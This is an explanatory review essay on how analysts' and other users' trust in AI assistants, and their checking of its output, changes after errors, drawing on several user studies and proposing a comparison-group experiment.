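Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *It's like a rubber duck that talks back*, studied 15 people using Bing Chat for data analysis. Participants said what they wanted, a researcher turned that into a prompt, and they discussed the result before deciding what to do next. Participants found verifying the answers frustrating. Because a researcher wrote the prompts and guided the discussion, the study is weak evidence of what people would do alone after an error.

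Drosos and colleagues also describe an earlier study of professional data scientists who used AutoDS, a tool that builds statistical models automatically. The data scientists were more confident in the models they had built by hand, even though the tool's models performed better. This resembles the 2015 forecasting experiments, in which people bet on their own forecasts over those of a better model. People may have more confidence in work they did themselves, even if they haven't seen the tool make an error.

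### Checks that miss the error

In Ipeirotis and Zheng's experiment, people using the assistant got fewer questions right than people writing SQL by hand. In both groups, more than half of the wrong answers were silent errors. The recordings help explain why participants didn't catch more of these errors. One person using the assistant said, "Okay yes, the query given by the AI is correct," and then said they would quickly verify it.

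Positive remarks were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When assistant users said something positive during a task, they got it right 57% of the time, compared with 38% when they didn't, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Among people writing by hand, the figures were 65% and 67%. Confusion was a better guide, as assistant users got 31% of tasks right when they sounded confused and 67% when they didn't. People writing by hand showed a similar gap (57% and 88%).

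These figures come from only four assistant users and seven people writing by hand. If the pattern holds, analysts deciding which answers to check should give more weight to whether they were confused earlier than to whether they feel satisfied now. Participants may not have done this, since assistant users looked at the table structure about as often per minute on hard questions (0.19 times) as on easy ones (0.21), though hard questions took longer.

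The experiment also offers evidence on whether analysts would be right to give up such an assistant. The assistant cut the time per question by about 31%, so both groups produced similar numbers of correct answers per hour (4.6 with the assistant and 4.2 by hand). But dividing each group's silent errors by its total working time gives about 2.4 per hour with the assistant and 1.2 by hand. On these figures, an analyst who went back to handwritten queries would lose very little correct output and pass on half as many plausible wrong answers. Both comparisons are rough because each group had only ten people.

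These results don't show how participants changed after an error. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, so a change between the third question and the ninth could come from experience or from differences between the questions. The researchers have no usable trust ratings. The system also didn't save the assistant's original query before the participant edited it, so its records don't show when someone caught a mistake. The researchers graded the answers afterwards, so participants had little chance to discover their silent errors. Jones and colleagues found that people using conversational AI hardly adjust to an assistant's past mistakes when they get no feedback.

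The assistant timed out on 11 of one participant's 12 questions, but the participant still spent four to seven minutes on each one. The participant had agreed to use this system for a fixed fee, so this persistence may not reflect unusual patience. An analyst with a deadline would probably have switched to another tool by the third question.

### A user who stopped doubting

People can also stop checking an assistant's work because it has done well, and whether this is a mistake depends on what they stop checking. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 16 SQL users to repair up to four faulty queries in a 90-minute session. Participants could use ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, for three of the queries and only a search engine for the other.

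One participant, a professional with more than six years of SQL experience, said he used language models "without doubt" for syntax questions because he had repeatedly seen them answer such questions well. This is a change in trust over time, but he reported it from memory.

His confidence is probably well calibrated. The database usually rejects a query with a misplaced comma or an invented function, so he would have seen most of the assistant's past mistakes of this kind and would see the next one within seconds. A good record on syntax is therefore strong evidence, and an occasional error does little harm. A good record on joins is much weaker evidence if nobody counted the rows, so dropping doubts after a run of good answers could be reckless for sales totals, though sensible for syntax.

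Other participants also trusted the model more for some requests than for others. One said it didn't tend to make mistakes with simpler queries, and another gave it only tasks he considered manageable. A third realised that the model "has no idea what the schema looks like", meaning it couldn't see how the tables were organised, and wrote his prompts differently from then on.

Rewording the next request after an error doesn't fit neatly under caution, aversion or overtrust. An analyst who learns that the assistant counted some orders more than once might trust it and check its work as much as before, but add a sentence to her next request: "An order can contain several products, so count each order once." If the added sentence works, she has dealt with the error with less effort than checking would take. A study that measures only trust and checking would not record this change, and her results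 might look like those of someone who had ignored the error.

Participants in this study knew that each query they received was faulty, but their checks often failed to catch mistakes in their repairs. Across all the tasks, with and without ChatGPT, they finished 37 repairs and got 13 wrong. They skipped verification on only three of the 37, so at least ten of the wrong repairs had passed some kind of check. Many participants traced the query clause by clause or ran it to see whether the output looked right. A few tested it on individual rows, and two said they would have built a small test database given time.

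### Sceptics who don't check

The people in the experiments above could read a query, but *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 people with no training or professional experience in data visualisation and no experience with tools such as Excel or Tableau. Each used ChatGPT, with no time limit, to make charts for three tasks about films or cars, such as showing a film investor which genres perform better.

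In 26 of the 60 sessions, participants got at least one chart that was hard or impossible to use, or wrote down a factually wrong conclusion. Yet they rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to verify the data, such as asking ChatGPT which equation it had used.

Eight of the twenty participants had voiced scepticism, one saying that ChatGPT can "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong", but only two of the eight tried to verify anything. One of the other twelve also did. These numbers are too small to tell whether scepticism made any difference.

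Some of the problems were nearly impossible to notice. Two participants got line charts of film budgets and earnings that looked almost the same in design but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted the average per film in one and the total for all films in the other. Each participant saw only one chart, so neither could see that the trends conflicted.

Participants reacted more when a problem was visible, but they usually asked for a repair without investigating further. Of 16 attempts to tidy up a cluttered chart, 11 failed. One participant said that a single adjustment "completely wrecked the entire chart". A failed repair shows the user that the assistant has limits, but it gives little indication of whether the numbers behind the chart are right. A successful repair may make the chart easier to read while leaving wrong numbers in place.

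ChatGPT gave participants little help in finding errors. It didn't identify a problem in any of the 42 charts that were hard or impossible to use, although it suggested an optional improvement in 30 cases. When one participant tried to verify a chart, ChatGPT described colour coding that the chart didn't have. A novice whose only way to check a chart is to ask the assistant again can therefore miss an error despite trying to find it.

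Lee and colleagues analysed patterns across all the sessions but didn't test whether participants became more careful from one task to the next. We can also infer little from their results about professional analysts, who know how to check a total even if they don't always do it. When novices don't check, it may be more because they don't know how than because they trust the assistant too much.

### Lower trust, unchanged reliance

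*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 26 NASA scientists and engineers, for whom skill was less of a problem. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. For one draft, they could question the model through an ordinary interface that linked its answers to passages in the papers. For the other, the interface also split each answer into separate claims, marked those the papers didn't support and showed what the answer had left out.

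Participants trusted the model less after using the more detailed interface (3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22, p = 0.015). The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft participants left alone:

reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

The score excluded small words such as "the". Someone who changed 40 of the 150 counted words in a draft would score 0.73, the average with the ordinary interface. The average with the detailed interface was 0.75, so people who trusted the model less edited its text very slightly less, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.313).

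Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people were short of time and found the new interface demanding, and participants did rate it as harder to use. An analyst could face the same problem if, just before a deadline, her assistant warned that a join had produced more rows than the orders table contains. She would probably trust the total less but might send it anyway if she had no quick way to fix it.

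However, the measure can't show whether people checked more. A participant who compares every claim with the papers and finds nothing to correct gets a reliance score of 1, as does one who never reads the draft. Participants clicked on more items in the detailed interface (12.5 on average, compared with 8.3), which might mean they checked more, but the numbers varied so much that the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.137).

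The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, for reasons that included finishing each task in under ten minutes without using the interface, entering gibberish, and reporting that the system was too slow to use. These exclusions were sensible, but some of the fast finishers may have been the people who relied on the drafts most. Because the experiment compared two interfaces, it is evidence that lower trust can leave behaviour unchanged, but it doesn't show whether people keep relying on a tool after they notice a particular error.

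### Ten days with a coding assistant

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed one group of people for longer. In spring 2025, 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego, attended a lecture on GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and tried it on a small task. They then spent ten days using it to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. They reported whether their trust had changed after the lecture and again after the project.

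| | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the lecture | 35 students (49%) | 24 (34%) | 12 (17%) |
| After the project | 28 (39%) | 17 (24%) | 26 (37%) |

More than twice as many students lost trust during the project as during the lecture. But average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only slightly, from 2.96 out of 5 before the lecture to 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project. Some students gained trust while others lost it, so the average doesn't show how much individual students' trust changed.

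Wrong code was a common reason for losing trust. Nine of the 12 students whose trust fell after the lecture mentioned it, as did about 14 of the 26 whose trust fell after the project. Yet about nine of the students whose trust rose after the lecture mentioned wrong code too. The instructor had deliberately shown cases where Copilot failed and explained how such systems produce their output. Afterwards, students' agreement that they knew what would happen the next time they used Copilot rose from 2.59 to 3.58 out of 5.

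Seeing an error in that setting may have made Copilot more predictable to some students, who may have described this as trust. They were hardly more willing to believe its output when they weren't sure it was correct (2.49, up from 2.42). If analysts react the same way, explaining how a double count arises could make them more comfortable with an assistant without making them more credulous. That would be a good outcome, but researchers who asked only one question about trust could mistake it for overtrust.

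After the project, 57% of the students whose trust had risen mentioned correct code, while 54% of those whose trust had fallen mentioned incorrect code. Copilot may have performed better for some students than for others, or the students may have judged similar performance differently. Shah and colleagues relied on surveys and didn't compare the answers with a record of Copilot's mistakes.

Many students also concluded that Copilot needs a competent programmer, because they had to find the right file or fix special cases themselves. Among those whose trust fell, 54% gave this as a reason, but so did 29% of those whose trust rose. The conclusion seems sound in both groups. We can't tell whether any of them would have stopped using Copilot, since the assignment required it.

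The students also got feedback on the feature they built, a menu option that takes the user to the place where a function is defined. They could click on it to see whether it worked. Analysts often lack this kind of feedback, because they can't check a sales total by clicking on it.

More experienced programmers may respond to errors by moving their checks to a different stage. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* describes interviews with 17 experienced developers who set limits for an AI agent in advance, planned the work with it, monitored it and reviewed the result. It also cites a study of 21 programmers who kept verifying code after accepting it. Suppose a developer finds that an agent has damaged a file and then forbids it to touch the folder containing it. She may then have good reason to review the agent's changes less closely than before, and someone who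 looked only at her reviews would wrongly conclude that she had become careless.

### Six months of growing use

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports on three surveys of students and staff at a German university over about six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. Their average rating of its reliability rose from 4.1 out of 8 in the first survey to 5.0 in the second, and was 4.9 in the third. The researchers also report that confidence in verifying solutions declined, and that participants were less sure they could prove a solution correct than that it was correct.

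That combination would be worrying in an analytics team, because people would be using the assistant more while feeling less able to check it. Participants also solved four mathematical problems, and the share of correct solutions fell from 95% on the simplest to 48% on the most complex. Meanwhile, the share who used AI to check whether something was correct rose from 52% to 70%. Checking with AI is a form of scrutiny, but an analyst who asks an assistant to check a total it has double-counted may get the same faulty reasoning again.

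The surveys can't show that individuals changed their minds, because each had a different group of participants. The first survey had 21 participants, the second 36 and the third 23. Suppose that ten people from the first survey returned for the second and still rated AI's reliability at 4.1 on average. If the 26 newcomers gave it an average of about 5.3, the overall average would rise to 5.0 without anybody changing their rating. The share of students also rose from 43% in the first survey to 61% in the second.

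Even if the same people had answered every time, the surveys wouldn't isolate the effect of errors, because the questions covered how people used AI, what they thought of it and how they solved problems, but not which mistakes they had caught. Someone who found a serious error in the second month would count the same in the average as someone who never noticed one.

Surveys that ask people to look back have a different weakness. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of participants said that false answers from language models had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said a lot. But some had apparently never heard of such errors until the questionnaire showed them one, and one participant wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." The same paper cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied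 on AI output without verifying it. A single survey can't show whether those employees used to check more, or whether an error ever led them to start checking.

### Errors, practice and newer models

People who use an assistant for a month get better at writing requests and learn which answers they can check at a glance. The company may also release a better model. Either could reduce checking whether or not the analyst has seen an error, so the experiment needs a group that never learns of one. The invented figures below show how misleading the results could be without that group.

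| Share of joins that analysts check | Before | One week after the error | One month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that learned of an error | 40% | 75% | 35% |
| Group that didn't | 40% | 38% | 20% |

A month after the error, it is still raising the first group's checking by 15 percentage points compared with the second group. Practice has lowered checking in both groups, and the error has offset part of that drop in the first. A researcher who followed only the first group would see analysts checking less than before the error, and might conclude that they had slipped back into overtrust. The comparison between groups would still be fair if everyone switched to a better model halfway through, because the switch would affect both groups. It doesn't show whether 35% is the right amount of checking.

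None of the longer studies has such a group. Shah and colleagues' students all attended the same lecture and did the same project, which was harder than the task in the lecture. Their loss of trust could therefore come from Copilot's mistakes, more practice or harder work, though the reasons they gave point at least partly to the mistakes. Over Hümmer and colleagues' six months, people's skills, the AI systems and the participants themselves could all have changed. The system can change even during a short study, as when ChatGPT's default model changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 before Sullivan and colleagues' last three sessions.

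A company might be able to make the comparison without planting errors, because the bad join in the kitchen query doesn't always produce a wrong total. Two analysts could use the same join in the same week, one for kitchen products and one for sofas, and only the first might get a wrong total and hear from the finance team. If the company's logs record when analysts open a query or count its rows, it could compare how much the two check over the following month. It would need many such pairs, matched on how many joins the analysts run, because those who run more are more likely to meet an error and may already have different habits. It should also wait until the month is over to tell the second analyst about the bad join, which is acceptable only if someone else checks her totals during that month without telling her.
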